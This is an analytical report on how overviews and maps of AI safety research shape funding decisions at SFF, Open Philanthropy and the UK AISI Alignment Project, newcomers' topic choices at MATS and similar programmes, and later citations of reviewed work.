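The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives temporary evaluators much more influence. Its main funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, sets out his priorities and chooses a new group of recommenders for each round. Applications first go to "speculation granters", trusted people who can approve small grants quickly. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had already received one of these grants, so much of the selection happens before the recommenders start.

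The recommenders then estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. They discuss and revise their estimates, and Tallinn decides how much money each recommender will allocate. A computer program then cycles through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 of that person's budget to the applicant for whom they estimate it would be most valuable, given what each applicant has already received.

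In a hypothetical funding round, two recommenders each have $2,000 to divide among three charities. The first rates each $1,000 given to charity A at 10, to B at 1 and to C at 6. The second rates A at 1, B at 10 and C at 6. The first gives everything to A and the second gives everything to B, so C gets nothing, although its average rating of 6 is higher than the others' 5.5. An overview that convinced one recommender of a charity's value could therefore move more money than one that slightly improved every recommender's opinion of it.

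The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) partly corrects for this with a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's estimates. In the example, it would give its money to C. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that the simulated recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. Three people on a track about AI and freedom accounted for $13.99 million, although SFF had expected that track to allocate $2–4 million. Zvi, the author of the donor guide, was one of the three.

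SFF's grant list can mislead donors who see only the totals and treat them as collective endorsements. SFF recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, but nearly all of it depended on three people. Only $46,000 came from the six recommenders on the main track. These six may have liked the organisation more than that amount suggests, because the program assigns less value to an applicant's next dollar once others have funded that applicant.

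Recommenders have very little time for each application. Zvi (2024) compared the process to "blitz chess" in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. He had well over 100 charities to evaluate and read most applications only once. Even the most promising usually got no more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He was most confident when somebody he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive achievement. He admitted that this favoured insiders and doubted that he had corrected for it enough. He also gave extra weight to organisations that other funders would find hard to assess, because those that were easier to explain could raise money elsewhere.

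The workload grew in 2026, when SFF received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. Zach, a recommender that year, complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that SFF had asked him to score his interest in 150 to 200 applications in one hour, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. He thought he had read none in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. SFF replied that recommenders had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided up the closer investigations. If a recommender spent all of the 30 hours SFF had asked for on those 50, each would get 36 minutes. Zach said the work took much longer than 30 hours. He still thought the resulting grants were moderately good.

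Neither Zach nor Zvi mentions consulting an overview during the process, though people this short of time would seem to be ideal readers for one. Zach noted that most recommenders had never done the job before, lacked information that professional grantmakers have, and could not follow an applicant from year to year. An annual review like Larks's could supply some of that history. Zach and Zvi may have read several overviews beforehand, and a recommender with 20 seconds for an application will rely heavily on what they already know about the applicant.

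### Other funders' lists and reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund has often explained its grants publicly. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, one of its managers recommended funding a researcher named Nikhil because his research directions looked promising and the manager learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to assess his work. An overview organised by agenda or institution would often contain little about the individual researchers the fund supports.

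The UK AI Security Institute refers to outside overviews more openly, but as reading for applicants. The institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that started in 2025 with over £15 million and published a long list of research questions. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, it conceded that many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate, which are ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For other ideas, it suggested applicants read lists and overviews from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. All three do alignment research themselves, so their lists reflect their own plans as well as the needs of the field.

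The institute's leaning towards debate resembles Open Philanthropy's bias towards familiar areas. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, had helped to invent the debate method in 2018. Outside specialists also wrote parts of the list. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) is the section on AI control, which covers ways to limit the damage from an AI system that nobody can trust. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, co-wrote it, so an applicant who read both the Alignment Project's list and Redwood's would get advice from some of the same people twice.

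*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. That requires some idea of what the community already values, but an overview is only one way to get it. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes a different way to find gaps. The team sketches a "safety case", a structured argument that an AI system is safe, and looks at how its claims and evidence depend on one another. A claim that nobody knows how to support becomes a research problem. This could reveal a gap that a catalogue of existing work would miss, because researchers may never have turned the problem into an agenda.

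By early 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that £5.6 million came from OpenAI and that the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI joined after the institute had published its list of topics, so one funder's list can also affect how another funder's money is spent. This effect may be limited, since the institute also welcomed proposals on unlisted problems.

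### When funders pay for overviews

Funders can also influence overviews. Matt Putz, who worked at Open Philanthropy, announced a planned $5,000 grant to Arb Research for an "Overview of AI Safety in 2024", apparently its review for that year. Arb had already raised about $10,000. Putz thanked Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, for bringing the project to his attention in a post that listed projects in need of money. This is unusually direct evidence that a public list led a professional grantmaker to make a grant.

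Open Philanthropy already had a call for proposals that would have covered the review. Chen was vaguely aware of the call but had not thought of applying for Arb. He thought Open Philanthropy mainly wanted projects of $100,000 or more, and that an application could take up to two days. Putz replied that his team made many smaller grants, but agreed that the review did not look like a typical project for the call. At least for this small and slightly odd project, Chen's list worked better than the funder's own description of its interests.

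The review might have appeared without this money, because Arb already had two-thirds of the combined total. Putz supported the review because he thought an overview of this kind was a valuable reference for the field, especially for newcomers. He did not mention that he or his colleagues would use it.

Coefficient Giving later also helped fund the 2025 review, in the same year as its own call for proposals. A funder can pay for a review without controlling its contents. But if the call led researchers to work on a topic and the review then included their papers, a reader could mistake the two documents for independent evidence that the topic was promising.

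### What money adds to a list

A funder's list can change what researchers work on without persuading them that a topic is worth their time, whereas an independent overview has to persuade them. Suppose a researcher thinks a daggered project would be twice as valuable as a starred one, but expects a 10% chance of funding for the daggered project and a 30% chance for the starred one. If the starred project is worth 1 to her, its expected value is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the daggered project's is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. She should therefore propose the starred project, even though she thinks the funder has its priorities wrong.

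Open Philanthropy's rules reduced this pressure. Its *Request for Proposals*, an updated version of the call, set no limit on the number of initial applications and required only 300 words for each, so the researcher could submit both ideas and let the evaluators choose. She could also describe work she already planned in the language of a starred topic, which would make the topic appear to grow even though nobody had changed what they were doing.

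Zvi has seen applicants respond to incentives in much this way. After the 2021 SFF round, he wrote that the process rewarded organisations for asking for large sums and for telling a legible story that linked them to credible people. In 2024 he saw many applications that did both, and he went through his ratings separately to correct for unreasonable requests. Some applicants may have learned from his account, but many organisations had larger plans by then and might have asked for more anyway.

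Applications to a call also show the funder what people would do with more money. An independent overview cannot easily collect this information, because published papers mostly show work already done. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. But the list affects who applies. If the daggers discouraged people with good moonshots from applying, the evaluators would have seen few such proposals and might have concluded that few good moonshots existed.

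### Private information and public lists

Private information probably matters more than anything published when grantmakers choose between organisations. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists special access to private information about grantees and their results among Coefficient Giving's main advantages. Its author also knew things about some of SFF's grantees that made him less optimistic about them, and wondered whether SFF's recommenders would have made the same choices with more time and context. The post was a recruitment advertisement, so he had a reason to stress how much expertise the job needs.

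A commenter who had sometimes served as an SFF recommender challenged this. SFF hires people for a month or two to give millions to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same without many more staff, and if it doesn't, SFF may be doing harm. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

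The grantmaker replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from a wider range of funders, or its next project may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. The funder's staff may not have time to investigate it again soon after its last grant. It may even have just received a large grant that outsiders haven't heard about. A donor reading a published list could not tell which reason applied, and the right decision would depend on the reason. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which explanation fitted each applicant.

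Before more money reached the field, a better directory might not have helped the biggest funder much. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving. When his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find few excellent projects ready to fund. An overview can help a funder find existing projects, but someone still has to investigate them and recruit people to start new ones.

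Overviews may still affect these decisions indirectly, through what grantmakers and the outsiders who advise on funding calls have read. Several grantmakers used to be researchers, and Benjamin Hilton, who leads the UK institute's alignment work, previously worked at 80,000 Hours, which publishes guides to careers in AI safety. If an adviser recommends a topic she first found in a review, the grantmaker will remember the conversation but may never learn about the review. Grantmakers' own explanations would then understate how much overviews matter, particularly for the choice of topics, where grantmakers rely on wide reading and many people's opinions.

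## Do newcomers choose what to work on from maps and reading lists?

Many newcomers want an overview of AI safety, and some say one helped them. There is much less evidence that overviews determine which agenda newcomers join. At MATS, which has published unusually detailed figures about its fellows, newcomers' topics depend heavily on which mentors have openings.

### What newcomers ask for

AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, ran a broad survey in early 2021. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that the academics who responded were much more interested than people in industry in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry wanted to know about jobs, internships and fellowships. Only 31 academics and 89 people in industry answered the question about what would help them. About half of all respondents probably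 came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so the survey may not represent newcomers in general.

A former member of AI Safety Support's staff added in a comment that many respondents had asked for help that already existed. She couldn't remember the proportion, but thought it was between 20% and 70%. Even at the bottom of that range, a better directory could have helped one respondent in five. A directory can help these people without changing their opinion of any agenda, because they only need to learn that a course or a funder exists.

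The same analysis covers 61 people who answered a survey for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Many also planned to read more, but only two said they would seek funding. Most therefore expected to join somebody else's organisation or programme, where others would have a say in what they worked on.

### Overviews written for newcomers

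Newcomers have written some of the overviews. Neel Nanda wrote in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* that he had spent months trying to get into the field and found it confusing. He spent about 20 hours on the document and consulted about 20 people. He wanted to explain why researchers with the same broad aim do such different things, from writing papers on decision theory to training language models to summarise text.

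Nanda therefore sorted research by its motivation. Some researchers start from a particular way that AI could cause a catastrophe and try to prevent it. Others start from a plan for building safe AI and test whether it would work. Others do work that seems useful in many possible futures, such as interpretability. The remaining categories were recruiting more researchers and "de-confusion", which means clarifying concepts such as intelligence and values. A reader who finds one of these arguments convincing can look up the work that follows from it.

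Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on their 2022 overview because they thought nobody had written a good account of who was doing what and why. They gave at least one opinion on each approach. They expected to get some things wrong and hoped readers would correct them, and they revised the entries on two organisations after people commented. Larsen wrote most of the post while he was a MATS participant and already had a mentor. What he wrote depended partly on conversations with the other participants, which he credited.

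According to *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, the original version of the AISafety.com map drew its entries from a public spreadsheet on which anyone could suggest corrections, and the organisation Nonlinear funded it through a bounty. The map is now part of a larger site. The site's launch post, *Resources for AI Safety*, called it a "list-of-lists" and an entry point for newcomers, and said that people often had trouble finding the right resources. A draft of the site's *About us* page puts its budget at about $100,000 a year, all from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This pays for one full-time and one part-time employee, and volunteers do the rest of the work.

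One reader of the launch post suspected that this kind of infrastructure makes a significant difference, but said they were not very likely to use the site in the next year because they already knew the field. If other established researchers feel the same way, the people best placed to spot errors in the map will rarely look at it.

Similarweb estimates that AISafety.com had 38,800 visits in October 2025, compared with 1.8 million for LessWrong and 279,500 for the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. The field's roughly 1,100 full-time staff would have had to visit AISafety.com about 35 times each to account for its traffic, so most of the visits probably came from other people. But the estimate covers the whole site, including its lists of courses, events and funders, and some people will have visited many times, so it doesn't show how many people looked at the map or changed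 their plans.

Introductory courses are also overviews, but in a course someone has decided what students read first. MATS used to prepare its participants with a course called Alignment 201. In winter 2023–24 it replaced most of this preparation with seven weekly discussions, each with a reading list. The fourth was about how people should prioritise AI safety research. By then the participants had been working with their mentors for several weeks, so the reading came too late to affect their first choice of agenda. It may have affected what they did next, but the typical participant attended only four of the seven discussions, and more than half would have preferred fewer.

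### Treating a map as canonical

Readers treat a map as canonical when they assume that its categories are the field's real divisions, that any work it omits was judged not worth including, or that an old edition is still current. Nanda cautioned that he found it hard to divide alignment research in a way that "carves reality at the joints", and that much of the work fits several of his categories.

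For example, he grouped interpretability with work that is useful in many possible futures, but he also thought it might help detect an AI that had learned the wrong goal, a problem he covered in his section on particular threats. A newcomer who cared only about deceptive AI might read that section, skip the one on generally useful work, and miss research that addresses their concern.

Omissions can mislead readers about both what research is about and where it happens. Larsen and Lifland were not very familiar with academic work, so they included only a few academics in their table. A student who took the table as complete could conclude that almost all alignment research happened at companies and nonprofits, and see little reason to look for a university supervisor.

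Old editions are a particular problem because the field changes so quickly. Larsen and Lifland guessed that Anthropic had about 35 technical staff, but the company had 5,300 employees when it went public in 2026. Nanda's document now carries a warning that it is "extremely out of date" and that he abandoned the unpublished parts. The AISafety.com map should stay more current because its maintainers keep updating it.

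It is harder to show that newcomers make these mistakes. Readers of *Map of AI Safety v2* expressed thanks and praised its "helpful typology", but their praise doesn't show that they used the categories to choose a career.

A clearer example comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, which reports how working alignment researchers rated the promise of different research directions. The survey took its list of directions from an earlier edition of the shallow review. This was a sensible way to avoid inventing another set of categories, but it limited the survey to one overview's divisions of the field. The respondents also thought that existing agendas did not cover the full range of plausible approaches, and the ratings cannot show what they would have thought of the missing ones.

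Readers don't always follow an overview's opinions, though. Larsen doubted that Anthropic's interpretability research would work on much more capable systems, because he expected larger models to be harder to interpret. He was far more enthusiastic about "eliciting latent knowledge", an attempt to get an AI to report what it believes about the world. About a year and a half later, more than half the presentations at MATS were about interpretability. His post may have persuaded some people, but it did not turn newcomers as a group away from interpretability.

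### Who chooses the topics at MATS?

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that MATS supported 63 participants that winter and that 52% of their presentations featured interpretability. The retrospective links this share to the participants' research interests, but it may not measure what newcomers wanted to study, because MATS first chose the mentors and then decided how many places each would get. The mentors then selected people to fill those places.

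The mentors also influenced what participants did after they arrived. Most often they "shaped" the projects, and some assigned topics or offered a list of options. The arrangements in MATS's *Summer 2026* also vary. The mentors of one cybersecurity group set the project's direction but give fellows considerable freedom in how to carry it out. One AI control mentor usually proposes several projects, though fellows can suggest their own. In another group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences.

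Nanda, who specialised in interpretability by then, mentored ten of the 63 participants in winter 2023–24. By the organisers' count, 44% of participants' research that winter was on interpretability, equivalent to about 28 people, so his group could account for more than a third of it. The figures don't show how many of the ten, if any, first became interested in the subject through his overview, or how many applied because he had more places than most mentors.

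Applicants did seem to want to work on interpretability. The organisers compared the interests of 1,331 applicants with those of 54 potential mentors for the next two programmes, and interpretability was the most popular subject in both groups. But applicants want to be accepted, so they have a reason to express interest in subjects that many mentors work on, just as Open Philanthropy's advice gave researchers a reason to propose its starred topics. The two groups could also have agreed because they had read the same thing or seen the same exciting results.

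The organisers then decided to reduce interpretability's share because they worried that a programme with about 60 participants could unintentionally steer a field they estimated at about 500 technical researchers. For summer 2024, they planned to cut interpretability from 44% to 35% of participants' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Interpretability was still the most popular subject among applicants, so applicants' preferences don't explain the planned shift.

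| Programme | What the organisers counted | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Participants' research | 44% | 17% | 18% |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | Participants' research | 35% | 27% | 17% |
| Winter 2026 | Posters | 31% | 24% | 11% |

The figures for evaluations in the first two rows include demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The last row comes from MATS (2026), which sorted its 87 winter fellows' 54 posters into six categories. Of these, 17 were on interpretability, 13 on oversight and control, 8 on governance and strategy, 6 on agency, 6 on evaluations and 4 on security.

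The fall in interpretability's share is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the organisers counted different things. Their categories also overlap. Several posters were about whether people can detect bad behaviour using a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. MATS put some of these under interpretability and others under oversight and control. Moving five posters from interpretability to oversight and control would have made oversight and control the larger category.

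MATS could change the mix of research agendas newcomers worked on because it had many more potential mentors than it could support. For its winter 2025 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 places, and MATS had about 80. An advisory board helped choose the mentors. When considering mentors for winter 2023–24, the organisers had asked what trusted experts thought of each person's agenda and how much it might reduce the risk of catastrophe. An overview might affect those judgements and so influence newcomers who had never read it.

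Competition for places has also increased. MATS had 429 applicants for winter 2023–24. The summer 2026 intake drew more than five times as many, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), but had only about twice as many places. Mentors' acceptance rates in the earlier programme already ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so a newcomer's chance of joining an agenda chosen from a map could have depended heavily on the mentor.

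MATS has also checked whether applicants who share its view of the risks do better. In 2026 it asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. If the score was used in early screening, that would account for some of the difference. Applicants also reported their previous involvement in AI safety, such as courses and research programmes, but the number of types they reported predicted their success barely better than chance.

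An applicant could have learned something close to the reference order from a course or a reading list, so knowing the standard account of the field might help in this way. But the order ranked risks by importance, and people who agree on that ranking can still choose different agendas. For example, two applicants might both put deceptive AI first, and one might apply to work on interpretability and the other on control.

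### Skills, jobs and friends

Newcomers' existing skills also narrow their choices. MATS defines its largest track by a method, experiments on real AI models, and recommends the track to anyone whose main tool is machine learning engineering. The track includes interpretability, control, evaluations and several other subjects, so an engineer can choose it before choosing an agenda.

Within that track, different groups look for different strengths. MATS (2026) analysed the summer 2026 applications and found that interpretability groups weighted mathematics and research skills heavily, whereas control and oversight groups favoured software engineering and skills such as communication. Suppose a good programmer with little mathematics reads a map, becomes interested in interpretability and applies to both kinds of group, but only a control group accepts her. Her topic would reflect her skills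 more than her reading, although the map might have been the reason she applied at all.

The same analysis found that applicants and research groups tend to "find each other late", and recommended making an early choice of group optional. Many applicants evidently arrive without having firmly chosen a mentor or agenda. An overview could influence them, but the programme's own descriptions of its mentors could influence them at least as much, because applicants read those when they have to choose, and each description is tied to a place they might get.

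SPAR, another programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, offered a similar list of 137 research projects for spring 2026, with a summary of each and labels such as "AI control" and "mechanistic interpretability". One project had both of those labels. The list works much like a map of the field, except that it leaves out topics SPAR has no mentor for.

Mentors are scarce partly because they teach things that are hard to write down. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, has argued that new researchers often need an apprenticeship for this reason. A student can use a reading list to decide which interpretability papers to start with, but a mentor can watch her run an experiment and point out that she is testing the wrong thing. A student who needs this help has a good reason to work with an available mentor, even if that means giving up her first-choice agenda.

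Some MATS participants would have worked on the same subject anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they would have done without the programme, one thought they would have done similar research with less mentorship. Another would have worked at university on a project less relevant to alignment, so for that person MATS changed the topic as well as providing support.

Surveys about careers suggest that other people matter at least as much as published guides. In the 2024 EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism, 34% mentioned 80,000 Hours when asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, and only personal connections came up more often (80,000 Hours, 2025). In a 2022 survey of its own users, 80,000 Hours found that the Effective Altruism Forum had influenced the careers of 64% of respondents and the EA Global conferences those of 44%.

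These surveys mostly reach people who are already involved, and the second reached only people who used 80,000 Hours. They also cover careers in many causes. The 64% would include both someone who left global health for AI safety because of the forum and someone who chose to study control instead of interpretability after reading a post there.

MATS alumni also emphasised people and credentials when explaining how the programme had helped them. In a 2025 survey reported by MATS (2026), 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, so it probably overrepresents alumni who did well. Still, these answers give newcomers a practical reason to prioritise the choice of mentor over topic, since a mentor's reference may help them get their next job.

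Available jobs influence people too. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers late 2025, describes a survey of 91 organisations that found about 181 new placements from its job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. A job board is a kind of directory, so these figures show that a list can help connect people with particular positions. This effect is much easier to trace than a map's, because employers can ask applicants where they saw the advertisement. But some of those people would have found the same job elsewhere, and an employer's choice of whom to hire is little evidence of how the candidates chose their field.

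### Forums, careers advice and shared beliefs

Ahmed and colleagues looked at several of these influences together. Their paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, an issue that Hendrix (2024) discussed in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. They described the people working on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how the group maintains itself by analysing four of its activities: forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

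They argued that these activities reinforce one another. Their hypothetical example is a computer science student who joins a university group, reads books such as *Superintelligence* and follows debates on online forums. She then takes a job at a technology company and, on the same forums, reads papers about making language models safer. She learns which problems matter from the forums and careers advice, and the research she reads on the forums relies on many of the same judgements. Members of the community then take its ideas into companies, universities and government. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* likewise links this culture to much of today's research and policymaking.

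Overviews could therefore reach newcomers second-hand, through friends and careers advisers, much as they may reach grantmakers. But the study describes how beliefs spread and does not measure how many people would have chosen differently without a particular forum or guide. The study's imaginary student had a group of friends, several books and a forum, and any one of these might have been enough on its own.

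The study also points to an omission that comparing AI safety overviews with one another would miss. It distinguishes AI safety from "AI ethics", a loose label for researchers and campaigners who concentrate on the harms AI already causes. A newcomer who starts with a map of AI safety may carefully compare interpretability with control without ever considering whether to work on those harms instead. The map could then greatly affect her career without making any agenda within AI safety more popular than another.

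### What a map could still change

A map is most likely to matter when a newcomer is first looking for a course, a fellowship or a group to join. The 2021 survey suggests that many people did not know about help that was already available, and AISafety.com has enough visitors to reach some of them. Surveys could easily miss a map's influence, because someone who found a mentor through a course might forget that a map led them to the course.

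The MATS figures also leave out rejected applicants, for whom a map may matter most. More than 2,000 of the applicants for summer 2026 did not get an offer. Among those accepted in winter 2023–24, 24% said they might otherwise have done alignment research on their own. Any rejected applicants who do the same will have to choose a topic without a mentor's list of projects, and may well turn to a public overview for ideas.

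## What happens to research after a review covers it?

Nobody has measured how many people or how much money an AI safety agenda gains because an overview covers it. Studies of other sciences have used citations to track what happens after a review. The largest found that most papers lose citations after a prestigious review covers them, though a minority gain. A randomised trial found that new Wikipedia articles changed the wording of later research and may have brought citations to the papers they listed.

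### Most papers lose citations

A review can bring the papers it discusses to more people's attention. It can also reduce their citations, because an author can cite the review instead of a dozen separate papers. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, looked for both effects in 5.9 million articles published between 1990 and 2016. They counted only articles in the Annual Reviews journals as reviews. The editors of these journals invite experts to summarise a field, so the reviews carry unusual authority.

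Reviewers favour well-known journals and active topics, so simply comparing reviewed papers with the rest would be misleading. McMahan and McFarland instead modelled how many citations each paper received in each year after publication. Citations typically peak after about five years, but the model gave every paper its own curve and accounted for the journal's standing, the subject, and the paper's length and number of references. The researchers then estimated how far a paper's citations departed from the expected curve once a review had covered it, excluding citations from the reviews themselves.

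They also controlled for how likely a paper was to be reviewed. They counted a near miss when a review left out a paper that researchers often cited alongside the ones it included. Papers with many near misses scored high on "reviewability". The score helps to separate the effect of a review from the effect of covering a topic that attracts reviews, although it can't capture all of an expert's reasons for choosing one paper over another. The results were similar without this control.

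On average, a paper received an estimated 11% fewer citations in each year after its first review. Among papers that Annual Reviews had covered, the median loss was nearly 40% per review. About 30% of these papers gained citations, and roughly one in eight of those more than doubled their citations.

The 11% and 40% differ mainly because they describe different papers. The 11% is for an average article in the whole sample, and Annual Reviews had covered fewer than one in eleven of the articles. The rest provide no evidence about the effect of being reviewed, and McMahan and McFarland thought these articles had probably pulled the average towards zero. In a simpler model that let the effect vary between journals but not between individual articles, the average loss was about a third. The 40% is therefore the better guide to what happened to a typical reviewed paper.

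By contrast, an earlier study, *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), followed biomedical papers from 1990 that first appeared in a review in 1992 or 1995 and found no significant change in their citations afterwards. The size of the loss may depend a lot on the field, since this study covered only biomedicine, and McMahan and McFarland's estimates imply smaller losses in medicine and the social sciences than elsewhere. Experts may also tend to review a topic just before interest in it fades, which the smooth curves in McMahan and McFarland's model might not fully capture.

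### A few papers become central

McMahan and McFarland drew a network of the papers in each review's reference list to find out which ones gained prominence. They linked two papers whenever a third cited both, and compared the seven years before the review with the seven years after. Before a review, the papers usually formed several tight clusters connected by a few papers. Afterwards the clusters loosened, and authors more often cited a small central group of papers alongside the others. Papers that were already prominent and that connected clusters were especially likely to become more central.

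One of McMahan and McFarland's examples is a 1996 review by George Roderick on the geography of insect populations, which connected several separate groups of researchers with recent work in genetics. Over the next seven years, publications on insect evolution and geography began to cite new research on genetic markers called microsatellites, while a cluster of papers on how species interact became sparse. They picked this case because it illustrated the pattern, so it adds little evidence that the pattern is common.

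The average changes were small. A stricter test compared about 6,500 Annual Reviews with similar articles published elsewhere. Clustering fell by 0.07 standard deviations more after an Annual Review than after a matched article. The difference was 0.21 when the comparison was with articles in general, so much of the drop probably happens in young fields anyway. But many of the matched articles were themselves reviews, so the stricter test mostly measures what the authority of an Annual Review adds to an ordinary review. Having any review at all could matter more.

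McMahan and McFarland argue that an area becomes recognised as a field through this process. Outsiders get a simple account of the area and a few papers to cite, but this weakens the specialised discussions inside each cluster. They show that the clusters became more closely connected, but did not measure whether more people started working in the area.

A research area can grow while most of its papers lose citations. Suppose a topic has 20 papers, and each year 100 new papers each cite three works on it. If they spread their citations evenly, each of the 20 papers gets 15 a year. After a review appears, each new paper cites the review, one of two bridging papers and one of the other 18, so those 18 now average about six citations a year.

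| Citations per year | Before the review | After, with 100 new papers | After, with 150 new papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review | – | 100 | 150 |
| Each of the two bridging papers | 15 | 50 | 75 |
| Each of the other 18 papers | 15 | 5.6 | 8.3 |

In the last column, the topic attracts 50% more new papers than before, but 18 of its 20 original papers have lost almost half their citations.

McMahan has pointed out that another reviewer might have put different papers at the centre. The choice of papers can also reinforce barriers in science, such as those linked to gender or race.

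### A randomised trial on Wikipedia

It is hard to rule out that research on a reviewed topic would have changed anyway. Thompson and Hanley (2017) avoided this problem in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* by running a randomized experiment. They paid chemistry PhD students $100 an article to write about graduate-level topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 they uploaded about half of the 43 articles, chosen at random, and withheld the rest. Wikipedia's editors merged some of the uploaded articles into longer pages, and the pages containing the uploaded material averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

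Thompson and Hanley then compared the wording of all 43 articles with papers published in 50 leading chemistry journals in the six months before the upload and from three to nine months after it, giving more weight to rarer words. Similarity to the withheld articles fell by 0.026 percentage points, as chemists moved on to other subjects. Relative to the withheld articles, similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.033 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.010, so the difference was unlikely to be chance. Average similarity was initially 1.48%, so this was a relative increase of about 2%.

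The effect was concentrated among papers already close to an article's topic. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Thompson and Hanley estimated that each Wikipedia article had influenced about 250 scientific papers to some extent. They first estimated that an article influenced 41 papers in one publisher's journals, then scaled that number up to the whole market. In 2017, they had instead expressed the effect as a change to about one in 830 meaningful words in a paper.

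The wording changed most in the introductions, where authors explain how their work relates to the rest of the field. The effect on methods sections was about half as large and only weakly significant, and in the 2017 version it was not significant. Chemists may be less willing to base an experiment on Wikipedia than to use it for background. But many would have planned their experiments before the articles were posted, so the trial could have missed a slower effect on methods.

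The evidence that Wikipedia brought citations to the papers it listed is much weaker. Thompson and Hanley studied 107 such papers. In models designed for count data, papers listed in the uploaded articles received 91% more citations than papers listed in the withheld ones. In an ordinary regression, the difference was about 21% and not statistically significant. Given its standard error, that estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of nearly a quarter to almost a doubling.

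One of the 2017 regressions gives another reason for doubt. When Thompson and Hanley controlled for how often each paper had been cited before the trial, the average effect of Wikipedia page views shrank to almost nothing. The uploaded articles may, by chance, have listed papers that were already more popular. Another regression suggested that page views helped highly cited papers more than obscure ones, which would fit the finding that reviews favour a few works. In 2017 they called the evidence on citations suggestive but not conclusive. The revision calls it causal, which seems too strong for results that depend so much on the choice of model.

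They also ran the trial with 45 econometrics articles, which each got only about 100 views a month. This version showed no clear average effect, but with so few readers it could hardly have detected one.

### Exposure and selection

Other research supports the idea that exposure can increase citations. Thompson and Hanley describe a study of a 1978 strike at *The New York Times*, during which its journalists kept writing about papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but the newspaper didn't publish their stories. Because the journalists were still selecting papers, researchers could separate the effect of publishing a story from the effect of selecting the paper. Publishing a story raised the paper's citations in the first year by 73%.

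In *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?*, Antonoyiannakis (2021) studied physics papers highlighted on eight platforms. Highlights predicted citations best where the vetting was strictest, which suggests that good editors choose papers that would have done well anyway. Similarly, if someone who writes an AI safety overview has good judgement, the agendas they praise will tend to grow even if the overview has no influence.

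Exposure can also have a large percentage effect but a tiny absolute one. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) found that inviting researchers to review a manuscript for a journal made them cite the manuscript's author 12–14% more often in later years. That amounts to only one extra citation a year for every 500 or so invitations, because most of the invited researchers would otherwise hardly ever have cited the author.

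### Why coverage might take citations in one case and add them in another

The Annual Reviews and Wikipedia results differ partly because of what authors can cite. Someone who learns about a topic from an Annual Review can cite the review, but someone who learns about it from Wikipedia will probably cite an original paper, since universities discourage citing an encyclopedia. An earlier study that Thompson and Hanley mention found that only 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly.

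The number of references also matters. The trial's Wikipedia articles listed two or three academic papers each, so every paper was prominent. Annual Reviews articles have much longer reference lists, and most of the papers on them can't become the standard example of a topic. The difference between the two results may also be smaller than it seems, because Wikipedia's effect on citations is so uncertain.

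A few works can come to dominate a field even without a review. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 16.7%, and the share of the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

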